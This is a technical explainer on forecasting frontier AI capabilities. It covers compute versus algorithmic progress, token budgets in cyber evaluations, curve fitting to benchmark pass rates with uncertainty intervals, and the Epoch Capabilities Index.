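C is a model's ability, a score estimated from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. F is training compute in FLOP, and k is the gain in ability for each unit of ln(F). The remaining term, b, is algorithmic quality, which covers anything that makes one model better than another with the same training compute.

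To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models within the same family, where the algorithms and data hardly change. They found 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, for an average of 0.168. Fitting one line through every model with a known compute gives 0.22. That figure is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the improvement attributed to compute comes from the algorithms.

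They then calculated b for each model by subtracting k × ln(F) from C. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, the ln(F) needed to reach a given ability fell by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which is about a sixfold fall in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6). The uncertainty is very wide, from no fall to a 50-fold fall, mostly because three small model families give only a rough estimate of k. Whitfill and colleagues, who measured ability by time horizon, estimated a yearly fall of about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

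With compute growing fivefold a year, the two parts are:

- compute: 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.168 × 1.609 ≈ 0.27 units a year
- algorithms: 0.297, or about 0.30 units a year

The part explained by compute and the remainder, b, add up to 0.57 units a year, close to the rise of 0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) that Ho and colleagues observed at the frontier. This agreement does not confirm the split, because b is defined as whatever compute does not explain, so the two parts have to add up to roughly the observed total. Other values of k, each with its own estimate of b, give almost the same total but a different split.

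The split starts to matter when compute growth changes. The table below shows the yearly gain in ability, calculated from these estimates, if compute grows more slowly and b keeps rising as before. These figures are not a published forecast.

| Yearly growth in training compute | k = 0.12, b rising 0.40 a year | k = 0.168, b rising 0.297 a year | k = 0.22, b rising 0.21 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
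| Fivefold | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Threefold | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Twofold | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

In the top row the three columns nearly agree, so plotting past scores against dates cannot show which column is right. In the bottom row, the first column's value is almost twice the last's. On the central estimates, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes 22 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 30 months if it doubles each year. An analyst who extended the earlier trend by release date after compute growth had slowed to that rate would expect the gain eight months too early.

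Even quite rough estimates of compute can be useful here, because the equation depends on the logarithm of F. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a model's expected ability by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the observed rate.

The fivefold growth rate is a weaker input because it describes the largest training runs, and the models with the most compute are not always the best. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. At k = 0.168, that growth of under 1.6 times a year would account for no more than about 0.07 of the 0.55 units gained each year. The other 0.48 would have to go into b, including the gains from reinforcement learning. Calling all of it algorithmic progress would be misleading, since by one estimate developers could increase the compute for reinforcement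 learning tenfold every four months. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that pace to last not much more than another year, because reinforcement learning would soon take up a large part of the whole compute budget. Some of the recent rise in b may therefore be a one-off.

### If compute slows, algorithms may slow too

The table is based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues think this unlikely, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic quality. Experiments raise that factor, although good ideas may get harder to find. Its growth rate eventually settles at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute for experiments and for training grow at the same pace, the growth rate of the time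 horizon is proportional to that of total compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. When they also included the number of researchers and assumed it kept growing, time horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

Under the central estimates above, halving the growth rate of compute means that it grows by a factor of √5 (about 2.24) a year. If b kept rising as before, ability would grow by 0.43 units a year and take 28 months to gain one unit, compared with 21 months at the old pace. If the rise in b also halved, ability would grow by 0.28 units a year and take 42 months to gain one unit.

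Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. In a version of the model where extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

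These long delays have little experimental support. The comparisons within Llama and Qwen test whether time horizon rises steadily with compute when algorithms stay the same. They do not test the assumption behind much of the delay, which is that algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute. The lines for the two families also flatten somewhat at the top. However, the delays would be shorter if AI systems sped up research enough to make up for scarce compute, a possibility the model excludes.

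Training compute may grow faster or slower than it has so far. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, developers would reach nine months around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the central estimates would give 0.51 units a year instead of 0.57. Developers could compensate by using more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

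### Internal dates, public dates and new checkpoints

Developers can have a model for months before the public does. When Epoch AI matched OpenAI's 2024 spending to particular models, it counted models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, which allows about three months between training and announcement. If time horizons double every four months, a three-month delay means the best internal model has a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the best public one's.

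Which date is better depends on the danger. For misuse by the public, it is the public release date. For accidents inside the company or theft of the model, it is the date the developer first had the model, which outsiders can rarely find out exactly. Using public dates instead shifts the trend line without changing its slope if the delay between the two dates is constant, but flattens the line if the delay grows. If the delay grew from one month to five over two years of internal dates, the public dates would span 28 months, and the slope would be 14% too shallow.

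Some models have no general release date. Claude Mythos Preview went only to trusted defenders, so a series of generally available models would leave it out. AISI concluded from the better results of the model's second checkpoint that a notable jump in capability does not always need a new model release. Giving both checkpoints the same date would put two different scores in the same month. It is more accurate to date each score by its checkpoint, or by when the evaluators received the checkpoint if its date is unpublished. A compute axis may not separate the two checkpoints, because training after pre-training adds little to the total.

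### Token spend as a third axis

Attackers cannot change how much compute was used to train a model, but they can decide how many tokens to spend running it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of run-time compute and did not level off. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. Analysts therefore usually plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, as they do training compute.

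Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger token budget makes the trend line against release date steeper as well as higher. Suppose that at 2.5 million tokens an old model scores 20% and a new one 40%, and that each doubling of the budget adds 2 points for the old model and 5 for the new. Going to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings, which raises the scores to 29% and 62%. The gap between the same two models widens from 20 points to 33.

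AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A slope that much steeper would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to fourteen.

The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took a model thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are also the tasks where newer models outperform older ones. However, on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, newer models did worse than their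 predecessors. On a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI attributes this to the lack of feedback, since extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. The effect may therefore be smaller on biology questions than on hacking tasks.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing model generations at the same wide range of token budgets. A projection against release date would then have a separate, labelled trend line for each budget, for instance 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens. As tokens get cheaper, more attackers can afford the larger budgets.

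### When each axis is the better choice

| Question | Better axis | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| When will the best public model reach a given score? | Public release date | Signs that growth in compute or spending is changing pace |
| What could a developer's next model do? | The developer's own compute, with reinforcement learning counted | A new training method that makes its earlier runs a poor guide |
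| What would a shortage of chips do to progress? | Compute, with several assumptions about b | Data from a period when researchers had less compute for experiments |
| What could an attacker with a fixed budget do? | Date, with one line per token budget | Scores that level off well within that budget |

For outsiders, release date is normally the better starting point because the dates are public and cover every developer. It also mostly outperformed compute when Pimpale and colleagues tested both on past benchmarks. Release date would lose this advantage if developers published total training compute, including reinforcement learning, for a series of frontier models. Experiments on families of models at frontier scale would also help, since the estimates of k come from much smaller training runs.

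How far ahead the projection goes also matters. On the central estimates, if the growth rate of compute halved now and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a date line would be too high by about three months of progress after one year and nine months after three. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the errors would be six and eighteen months. A date line is therefore often good enough for the next model or two, but a projection several years ahead should include at least one alternative in which compute growth slows.

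## Fitting curves to pass rates from a handful of models

An analyst plotting comparable scores against release dates often has fewer than ten frontier models, which is too few for the fit alone to show which curve is right. How evaluators build the task suite is a better basis for choosing a curve.

### Why a pass rate traces an S

Suppose that every task has a difficulty d, that every model has an ability a on the same scale, and that a model passes exactly those tasks whose difficulty is below its ability. Its pass rate is then the share of tasks with d below a. Call that share F(a). If ability starts at a₀ and rises at a steady speed v, the pass rate at time t is

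p(t) = F(a₀ + v × t)

The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many tasks the evaluators wrote at each level of difficulty. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks over seven levels, with 1, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 1 tasks, and each model in a series can do one more level than the last. The models pass 5%, 15%, 35%, 65%, 85%, 95% and 100% of the tasks. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 10 points, then 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5. If every level had the same number of tasks, the scores would rise in a straight line. If the suite had clusters of easy and hard tasks with none in between, the scores would level off for a while even though progress had not slowed.

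Real suites often have most of their tasks at middle difficulties. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 hacking tasks: 18 at the level of a technically minded beginner, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years of experience) and 8 at expert level. A model that had mastered only the beginner tasks would score 26%, and mastering each further level in turn would raise its score to 61%, 89% and 100%.

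A logistic curve results from one particular hump, a bell shape very close to the normal distribution. If its centre is m and its spread is s, then

F(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − m)/s))

Substituting a₀ + v × t for a gives the logistic curve with steepness k = v/s and midpoint t₀ = (m − a₀)/v. A suite with a narrow range of difficulty therefore produces a steep curve even if models improve slowly, so an analyst can't use k to compare the speed of progress on two suites.

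Models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get harder, which makes the S-curve of pass rates wider but keeps its shape. US AISI (2024), the US government's AI Safety Institute, published task-by-task results for five models on the 40 Cybench hacking challenges, along with the time the fastest human team took on each. The models succeeded in about 80% of attempts on the 11 challenges that a team solved within 11 minutes, about 17% on the 16 that took between 20 and 85 minutes, and none on the 13 that took longer. Success did not depend only on human solve time. All five models failed a 29-minute challenge, while OpenAI's o1 solved a 42-minute one on every attempt.

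### Three formulas and one series

Suppose three frontier models, tested half a year apart, score 5%, 9% and 16%. Let t be the number of years since the first test. The analyst can try three formulas:

- linear: p = c + b × t
- exponential: p = p₀ × e^(r × t)
- logistic: p = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The simplest way to fit any of them is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the values y, then

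slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

and the line passes through the point (t̄, ȳ). For the linear fit, y is the pass rate itself. The average date is 0.5 and the average score is 10%, so the slope is (0.5 × 5 + 0 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 0.5 = 11 points a year. The line starts at 4.5% and reaches 50% after 45.5 ÷ 11 = 4.1 years.

The other two formulas become straight lines after a change of scale. For the exponential, y is ln(p). For the logistic, y is ln(p/(L − p)), and the analyst has to choose the ceiling, L, first. This table has two logistic fits, one with L = 100% and one with L = 60%.

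| Curve | Slope per year | Fitted scores at the three tests | Projection for a fourth model at 1.5 years | Date of the 50% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.16 | 5.0%, 9.0%, 16.0% | 29% | 2.0 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.29 | 5.0%, 9.1%, 15.9% | 27% | 2.3 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 1.39 | 5.0%, 9.2%, 15.9% | 25% | 2.9 years |
| Linear | 11 points | 4.5%, 10.0%, 15.5% | 21% | 4.1 years |

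The curves reach 50% at dates up to two years apart, yet each fits every score to within one point. A fourth model might not show which curve is right, since their projections for it differ by only eight points. The exponential would pass 100% at 2.6 years. The straight line assumes that a suite's tasks are spread evenly over difficulty, which is true of few suites.

### Counts of passed tasks

On a 40-task suite, a score of 5% means two passed tasks. Least squares on logits gives all three scores the same weight, although a score based on two passed tasks is much less certain on the logit scale than one based on six. It also fails if an early model passed no tasks, since a score of 0% has no logit. The analyst then has to drop the model or make up a small score for it, and the choice affects the slope.

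Binomial likelihood avoids both problems. If a model's true pass rate is p, the probability that it passes x tasks out of n is

P(x) = [n! ÷ (x! × (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

With x = 2 and n = 40, this probability is 28% for a true rate of 5%, and about 14% for a true rate of either 2% or 10%. So two passes out of 40 point to a rate of about 5%, but they are only half as likely under rates well below and well above it. To fit a curve, the analyst computes p from the curve at each model's date and looks for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable together. That amounts to maximising

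ℓ = Σ [x × ln(p) + (n − x) × ln(1 − p)]

Each model then counts in proportion to the information in its score, which on the logit scale is n × p × (1 − p). In the example, the 16% score gets 2.8 times the weight of the 5% score. The 50% mark stays at 2.3 years because the three points already lie almost exactly on a logistic curve. The fit could also include a model that passed none of the 40 tasks half a year before the first test. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts a true pass rate of 2.7% for that model, and a model with that rate would pass none of the 40 tasks about one time in three.

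The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. In the US AISI tests, GPT-4o made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeded 21% of the time. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 2 points, but US AISI calculated it from the spread between tasks and got 5.8 points. An analyst using binomial likelihood should therefore set n close to the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. With n = 40, the standard errors on the three example scores are 3.4, 4.5 and 5.8 points.

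### Why early scores leave the ceiling open

On a logistic curve with ceiling L, a score p grows at a proportional rate of k × (1 − p/L). When p is much smaller than L, this rate is close to k whatever the ceiling is. Between the first test and the third, it falls by 12% in the fit with a ceiling of 100% and by 20% in the fit with a ceiling of 60%. To choose between the two ceilings, an analyst would have to tell these declines apart using scores that are each uncertain by several points.

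It is possible to solve for the ceiling directly, since three exact scores at equal intervals determine a logistic curve with three unknowns:

1/L = (1/(p₁p₃) − 1/p₂²) ÷ (1/p₁ + 1/p₃ − 2/p₂)

A logistic curve through scores of 5%, 9% and 16% has a ceiling of 261%, which is impossible for a pass rate. If the third score had been 15%, the ceiling would be 45%, so the score would never reach 50%. If it had been 17%, no logistic curve would fit, because the score would be growing faster than an exponential. On a suite of 40 tasks, each of these one-point changes in the third score is less than half a task.

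More precise scores would not fully solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then slow down. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so even unlimited perfect data from before then could not distinguish them. A logistic curve appears to avoid this problem only because its formula links the early slowing to the final ceiling. An analyst who fits one without an independent reason to believe that link holds gets what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

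When the score is still far below the inflection point, the estimated ceiling is extremely uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, a 2021 paper on fitting growth models, found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when its simulated data covered only the early and middle parts of the curve. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, fitted S-curves also tend to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues saw the same in a simulated epidemic, where the estimated inflection point kept landing near the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

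When forecasting dangerous capabilities, setting the ceiling too low is worse than setting it too high, because it makes a threshold look distant or unreachable. *Forecasting* advises favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. For a pass rate, it is usually better to fix the ceiling than to estimate it, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues fixed it at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which scores can exceed 1, where they used 1.67. The fixed value still needs checking against the tasks. If 6% of the tasks are faulty and the true ceiling is 94%, the 50% mark in the example hardly moves, but the 90% mark moves from 4.0 years to 4.6.

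### Intervals for the crossing date

The date on which a fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a few passed tasks. This table gives the crossing date when the first or last model passes one more or one fewer of the 40 tasks. The curve is logistic, with a ceiling of 100%, and is fitted by least squares.

| Change to the scores | Date of the 50% mark |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years |
| First model passes one fewer | 1.8 years |
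| First model passes one more | 3.0 years |
| Last model passes one more | 2.0 years |
| Last model passes one fewer | 2.7 years |
| First passes one fewer, last passes one more | 1.6 years |
| First passes one more, last passes one fewer | 3.9 years |

The two combined changes are equally large, but one brings the crossing date forward by eight months and the other delays it by nineteen. The time to crossing is a distance divided by a slope, so underestimating the slope shifts the date more than overestimating it by the same amount. As the slope approaches zero, the date moves towards infinity, which is why intervals for crossing dates have a long late tail.

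A bootstrap turns this sensitivity into an interval. The analyst builds many artificial data sets from the real one and fits the curve to each:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the 40 in the suite, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model, because a suite that happens to be easy is easy for all of them.
2. If there were several attempts at each task, redraw the attempts within each task too. AISI does both when it puts uncertainty bands on its cyber time horizons, using 1,000 resamples.
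3. Recompute every model's score, fit the curve and record the crossing date.
4. Repeat several thousand times, sort the dates and read off the percentiles. For an 80% interval, these are the 10th and the 90th.

Some resamples will give a flat or falling line, which never reaches the target. These count as later than every other date, and discarding them makes the interval end too early. They also make the median a better summary than the average, which a few very late dates can shift by almost any amount. If the first model's 5% consists of two tasks that it always passes, about 13% of the resamples contain neither, and the model scores 0% in them. Least squares on logits can't handle those resamples, but binomial likelihood can.

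Resampling tasks shows how much the date depends on which tasks the evaluators happened to write, but not how much it depends on which models developers happened to release. The analyst can also resample models to capture that second dependence, but three models are too few. One in nine resamples would contain the same model three times, which leaves no trend to fit. Two-thirds would contain only two different models, so a straight line would fit perfectly. Pimpale and colleagues had longer series and used 10,000 bootstrap samples, but still warned that their samples were small. Their interval for a high score on Cybench ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

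With few models, it is easier to leave out one at a time and refit. In the example, the logistic date with a ceiling of 100% then moves only between 2.27 and 2.33 years. This range is much narrower than the one from a single task because the three scores lie close to a logistic curve. A narrow leave-one-out range therefore shows that no single model drives the result, but it doesn't show that the date is precise. The straight-line date varies much more, from 3.4 to 5.6 years. It is latest without the last model and earliest without the first, which suggests that the line has the wrong shape. For a real series, AISI's leave-one-out range for the doubling time of cyber time horizons is 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would put an eightfold rise 12 to 15 months away.

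None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about which curve to use. A bootstrap of the logistic fit produces only logistic dates, and a bootstrap of the exponential fit only exponential ones. Goodness of fit is little help in choosing between them. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit "alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". The interval would better reflect this uncertainty if the analyst used several curves in the same bootstrap, for example a logistic with a ceiling of 100% in half of the resamples, one with a lower ceiling in a quarter and an exponential in the rest. Three scores are too few to determine those weights, so the analyst has to choose and publish them.

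### The UK institute's cyber scores by level

AISI publishes success rates on its cyber tasks by difficulty level, though it gives most of them only in charts. Its written figures, with two values for Claude Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, are these:

| Level | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
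|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | | | | About 95% |
| Apprentice | Under 9% | Just over 10% | 50% | About 85% |
| Expert | None | None | First successes | 73% |

Only the apprentice row has enough numbers for a fit. It includes scores of 9% in December 2023 and 50% in October 2025, the last month from which the institute included models. For April 2026, a straight line through those two scores gives 61%, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 65%, and an exponential gives 80%. All three are below the 85% that Claude Mythos Preview scored. That score also rules out a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60%, which was compatible with both earlier scores.

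The dates are nearly as uncertain as the scores. If the model that scored 50% came out in August 2025 instead of October, the logistic projection rises to 72% and the exponential to 99%. The UK AI Security Institute also dates each model by its first release, even when it tested a later checkpoint, as it did for some pre-2025 models. Those early scores may be too high for their dates, which would make the trend look slower than it was.

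Sampling noise could account for part of the gap between 65% and 85%. If the scores come from the 25 apprentice tasks in the institute's 70-task set, the standard error is up to about 10 points for a score of 50% and 7 points for a score of 85%. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend in time horizons, so a real jump is also likely.

One more published result on apprentice tasks is not comparable with the scores in the apprentice row. In December 2024, the US AISI report, which also covered the UK institute's tests, gave Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46%, but this is a pass@10 score on 13 tasks, while the other scores are pass@1. Including it next to the 50% of 2025 would make progress appear to have almost stopped.

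The expert row is harder to use. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A score of zero doesn't rule out substantial ability, because a model with a true success rate of 31% would still fail all of eight tasks about one time in twenty. Zeros can be included in a binomial fit, but they don't determine a slope. With only zeros and a single later score of 73%, the best-fitting logistic curve is infinitely steep.

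An analyst in April 2025 might have applied the steepness from the apprentice row, 0.105 per month, to expert tasks. In the derivation of the S-curve, harder tasks have a later midpoint but the same steepness if their difficulties are equally spread out. If the best model scored 5% on expert tasks at the time, this steepness would have put the expert score at 73% in mid-2028. The score actually reached 73% in only a year. Part of the difference comes from the token budget, since the institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on expert tasks in its 2026 comparison, against 2.5 million on apprentice tasks. The 73% is also imprecise, with a standard error of up to 16 points if it rests on eight tasks.

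### Fixed ceilings and anchored curves at TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench is a public website that shows projections for several dangerous capabilities side by side. The Existential Risk Observatory runs it with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The site matches public benchmarks to nine dangerous capabilities listed in a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and links combinations of these capabilities to scenarios in which AI systems take over.

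According to its *Benchmarks* page, TakeOverBench fits S-curves to the record scores on benchmarks with a maximum and exponentials to measures without one, and starts each projection at the latest record. The page's description of the method does not give the S-curves' ceilings, which matter a great deal for benchmarks whose records are still low. In a copy from April 2026, the record was 23% on ForecastBench, which the site uses for political strategy, and 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The site also lists METR's time horizon as 12%, although a time horizon has no maximum, so someone must have chosen a task length to count as 100%.

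One reason to anchor a fitted curve to the latest record is that a curve passing below it predicts a current score that a model has already beaten. The simplest way to anchor the curve is to keep its steepness and shift it in time until it passes through the record. Suppose the fitted curve is at 40% today, the latest model scored 50%, and the steepness is 1.3 per year. The fitted curve reaches 80% in 1.4 years and the anchored one in 1.1, about four months sooner. The anchored date is better if the latest model marks a lasting improvement, but if the model passed a few tasks by luck, as record-setting models often do, anchoring builds that luck into every later prediction. On 40 tasks, the standard error of a score of 50% is 8 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be noise. Plotting both curves shows how much the latest model changes the forecast.

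An anchor can also be out of date. In April 2026, the records for RepliBench and ChemBench (a chemistry test) were 13 months old, and both belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledges that nobody has published recent models' scores on many leading benchmarks, and the site displays the age of each record. A projection from an old record forecasts months for which newer models already exist and could be tested. The site's Cybench record was 55%, set by Claude Sonnet 4.5, six months after that model's release. Anthropic's much higher scores for later models came from a different set-up, so the site could not simply add them to its series. Even so, a curve starting at 55% was well behind what the best models could do.

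## Converting pass rates into an ability scale without an upper limit

A single suite saturates too soon to show a long trend, and pass rates from different suites should not be plotted together as one series. An ability scale with no upper limit addresses both problems. The simplest version applies the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), to the pass rates on one suite.

### The logit of one suite

The logit has no upper limit because it stretches the ends of the percentage scale. This table shows the effect on a suite of 40 tasks. The standard error of the logit is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the pass rate.

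| Tasks passed | Pass rate | Logit | Gain from one more task | Standard error of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 36 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 38 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 3.66 | infinite | 1.01 |

Passing one more task adds seven times as much to the logit at 95% as at 50%. That makes sense if the last tasks are the hardest, but it also magnifies luck, since the standard error more than doubles. Faulty tasks also distort the logit more at high pass rates. If two of the 40 tasks are impossible, a model that passes 37 has failed only one task that it could have passed. Its logit is 3.61 when calculated from the 38 possible tasks, compared with 2.51 when calculated from all 40.

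Anthropic's Cybench scores are a real example of the stretching. On the set of 39 challenges, the 22-point step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60%) to Claude Opus 4.5 (82%) is 1.11 logits. On the later set of 35, the 7-point step from Claude Opus 4.5 (89%) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (96%) is 1.09 logits. The size of the later step is much less certain, because a score of 96% leaves only one or two failed challenges.

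Logits also let an analyst join the two sets. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested on both, and its logit was 0.57 higher on the smaller set, so that set was easier by about that amount. Subtracting 0.57 from Claude Sonnet 4.6's logit of 3.18 gives 2.60, or an expected 93% on the older set. The three models then form one series at 0.41, 1.52 and 2.60. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100%, so the analyst can only conclude that they are higher. The link depends on a single model and assumes that the smaller set is easier by the same amount for every model.

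### Joining many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues do this on a larger scale, with many models linking the benchmarks. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b with one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if all the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

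Suppose an easy suite has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and four models have these scores:

| Model | Easy suite | Hard suite | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The abilities of W, X and Y are the logits of their scores on the easy suite. Y scores 50% on the hard suite, so that suite's difficulty equals Y's ability, which is 2. X's ability is one unit lower and it scores 12%, a logit of −2, so the slope is 2. Z scores 88% on the hard suite, a logit of 2, which puts it 2 ÷ 2 = 1 unit above the difficulty, at 3. W and Z have no suite in common, but the scale still places them three units apart. The calculation needs two models that took both suites, one to find the hard suite's difficulty and the other to find its slope.

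Real scores don't fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They leave out models with three or fewer scores. The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The differences are in percentage points, so a score of 100% doesn't cause the problem it does on the logit scale. Four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs have no score, but there are about five scores for each of the 253 numbers being estimated.

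The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Without an anchor, an analyst could not compare abilities from different fits. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Anchoring to other benchmarks changed the estimates very little.

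Difficulty estimates for new, hard benchmarks tend to be too high. When every model scores near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, which makes the slope hard to estimate. For example, suppose the best model has an ability of 2.5 and scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is then 6.4 if the slope is 1, but 3.5 if the slope is 4. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% in seven years in the first case and in under two in the second. An analyst should therefore give a wide range for the date on which models will master a benchmark when their current scores are near zero.

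The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues use average benchmark scores instead of pass or fail results on single questions. They count MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, as one number per model. This lets them include benchmarks without published question-level results, but it makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

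### How well one number describes a model

Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year at the frontier. To test how much this result depends on their choice of benchmarks, they dropped some at random 100 times. The median rise was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also compared ability with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high figure is easy to get by chance. The fitted line multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, for each unit of ability. A rise of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the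 time horizon by 7.6 a year, doubling it about every four months.

A single ability score can miss a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted from its overall ability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic has optimised more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

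Developers might also train towards the benchmarks they report publicly. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities separately from those benchmarks and from others. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

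Epoch AI applies this method to new data as they appear and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. On the original scale those models are 0.84 units apart, so one unit is about 24 points. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

Epoch AI corrects the scores before fitting. For multiple-choice tests, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as 0%. For benchmarks with known errors, it rescales them so that the highest score achievable despite the errors counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower three tiers, so a published score of 25% on those tiers counts as 25 ÷ 57, or 44%.

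Epoch AI has also published index values alongside benchmark scores for many models, which makes the scale easier to interpret. The three benchmarks here are GSM8K (school maths problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American maths competition) and the lower tiers of FrontierMath.

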